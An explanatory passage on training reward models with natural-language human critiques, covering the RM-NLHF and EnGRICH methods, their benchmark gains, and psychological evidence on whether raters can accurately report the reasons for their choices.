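Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, found that models often reach correct verdicts but give flawed critiques. On HelpSteer3 pairs, the critique was flawed for 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 44 percent of those from a reward model with seven billion weights. The researchers counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not match the human critique well enough, so some may have given good reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

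The RM-NLHF method adds a bonus to the reward when the model's verdict is correct and its main points overlap enough with a person's, as measured by another language model. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labeled as correct or incorrect, GPT-5 mini's judgments matched the labels 49 percent of the time when it judged the critiques unaided, and 86 percent when it compared them with human ones. That suggests the human critiques contained information GPT-5 mini lacked. However, the sample is tiny, and the gap would be inflated if the researchers had relied on the human critiques when labeling.

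Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues train a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without them. Li and colleagues use a more detailed version of this idea:

1. A large model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each of the 12,000 human critiques into a checklist of points that a good critique of that pair should make.
2. A smaller model learns to write such checklists from the prompt and responses alone, so it can also write them for 48,000 pairs that have labels but no critiques.
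3. Another small model marks which points the reward model's critique makes correctly (m), omits or covers only partly (u), or gets wrong (e).
4. If the verdict is correct, the reward model earns a bonus proportional to

$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

This score is 0.67 when three points are correct, one is missing and one is wrong. A wrong point lowers the score more than a missing one. When every attempt at a pair reaches the wrong verdict, the reward model also revises one critique using the marked checklist.

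The table gives the accuracy gain, in percentage points, over similar training that rewards only correct verdicts. All the human critiques came from HelpSteer3, so the last two columns indicate how well their benefit carries over to other kinds of comparison.

| Method and model | Gain on HelpSteer3 | Average gain on six other benchmarks | Range on the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-NLHF, Qwen 7B | 2.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
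| *EnGRICH*, Qwen3-4B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.4 |
| *EnGRICH*, Gemma3-12B | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.1 to 4.2 |

All 21 differences are positive, which chance is unlikely to explain, although it could explain a gain of a point or two on a single benchmark. Reasons therefore improved accuracy on pairs unlike those the annotators had explained. These pairs were partly familiar to the models, since the label-only data in *EnGRICH*, for example, included creative writing from the same source as one of the benchmarks. Every attribute the benchmarks test appeared somewhere in the training data.

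Most of the benefit seems to come from applying people's criteria to new pairs. When Li and colleagues used checklists only for the pairs with human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 67.4 percent, the same as with verdicts alone. The equivalent setup in RM-NLHF did worse than training on verdicts alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the inconsistency of rewarding some pairs by one standard and the rest by another.

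It is less clear how much of the gain in *EnGRICH* comes from people. Li and colleagues varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 pairs and labels the same, and accuracy rose with the number of critiques. But every additional critique came with a checklist written by Qwen3.7-Max, a much stronger model than the ones they were training. Separating the two contributions would require a control in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote checklists without seeing the human critiques.

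### Whether people know their reasons

All of this assumes that raters can report why they chose as they did. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

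In a 2005 study of "choice blindness", Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people did not notice the swap and explained a choice they had not made, some by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

These experiments used choices with little at stake, but reports about preferences can also mislead in more realistic tasks. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) asked people to rank features by importance and tried to predict their choices from the rankings. The rankings predicted choices poorly, and weights learned by asking questions predicted them better. People may not have known what mattered to them, but some of the error may also have come from converting rankings into predictions, because a ranking does not show how much more one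 feature matters than the next.

Raters may also give the reason that is easiest to put into words. Suppose 16 attributes decide equally many choices, but raters can articulate only four of them and name one of those four at random when the real reason was another attribute. A stated reason then supplies 0.5 bits of information about which attribute decided the choice, instead of 4. A learner that takes the reasons at face value overestimates by a factor of four how often each of the four decides a choice, and never learns of the other twelve. Collecting more reasons makes the learner more confident in these errors without correcting them.

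### Checking reasons against choices

Developers can treat a rater's stated reason as a hypothesis and test it on the same person's further choices. Suppose a rater says they chose a reply for its candor, and the learning system assigns that reason a 60 percent probability of being true. The system can then show the rater pairs of replies that differ mainly in candor. If a rater who cares about candor picks the more candid reply 85 percent of the time, and one who doesn't picks at random, about ten comparisons should raise the probability to 95 percent if the reason is true. Showing each pair in both orders would also show whether the rater favors the reply on the right.

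Wojtowicz and colleagues tested reasons this way in experiments on moral dilemmas and movies. After each of 20 choices, some participants saw three inferences the model had drawn, such as a liking for emotional depth in movies. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale. The table shows how much this feedback improved predictions of a person's other choices, compared with learning from the choices alone on the same named dimensions.

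| Choices between | Feedback on the model's inferences | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in moral dilemmas | Confirm or remove | +4.5 |
| Actions in moral dilemmas | Five levels | +2.3 |
| Movies | Confirm or remove | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Movies | Five levels | +2.6 |

The feedback helped most after a few choices, and its advantage shrank as choices accumulated. The number of bits it could supply did not predict how much it helped. Three confirmations can supply up to 3 bits per choice and three five-level answers up to 7, but the confirmations did better on dilemmas. Participants could respond only to the dimensions on the screen, so the experiment did not test whether people can name something missing from the model.

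Participants also preferred summaries of their tastes that used their feedback, even in the movie condition, where the feedback did not improve predictions. People may therefore tell a developer that a description of their values sounds right even when it does not help predict their choices.

A rater's stated reason can be informative even when it fails to predict the rater's choices. For example, a rater may choose longer answers out of habit while sincerely believing that accuracy should come first. The stated reason is then wrong as a prediction of behavior, but it may be a better guide than the choices to what the rater would endorse on reflection. More choices made with the same habits cannot show whether it is. Asking the rater to reconsider the choice in light of the stated reason could help, but the rater might change either one to make them agree.

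### How the learner reads a reason

Finally, how a model interprets a rater's explanation again depends on its prior. "More respectful" could mean more polite, or more willing to tell a grieving person the truth. If pretraining makes one model favor the first reading and another the second, the same explanation will teach them different things. The problem is greater when a model also writes the explanation. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) added generated rationales to existing preference data instead of collecting them from the people who had made the choices. Like labels from a model, such rationales add no information about the raters beyond what the generating model already had or was shown.

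When raters explain their choices, developers can also test their interpretation of those explanations. To find out what a rater means by "respectful," for example, they can show the rater a polite but evasive reply and a blunt but honest one and ask which is more respectful. If the rater gives the answer that fits their meaning 85 percent of the time, about three such questions are usually enough to make one of two equally likely readings 95 percent probable. This works only if the learner's candidate readings include the rater's meaning.
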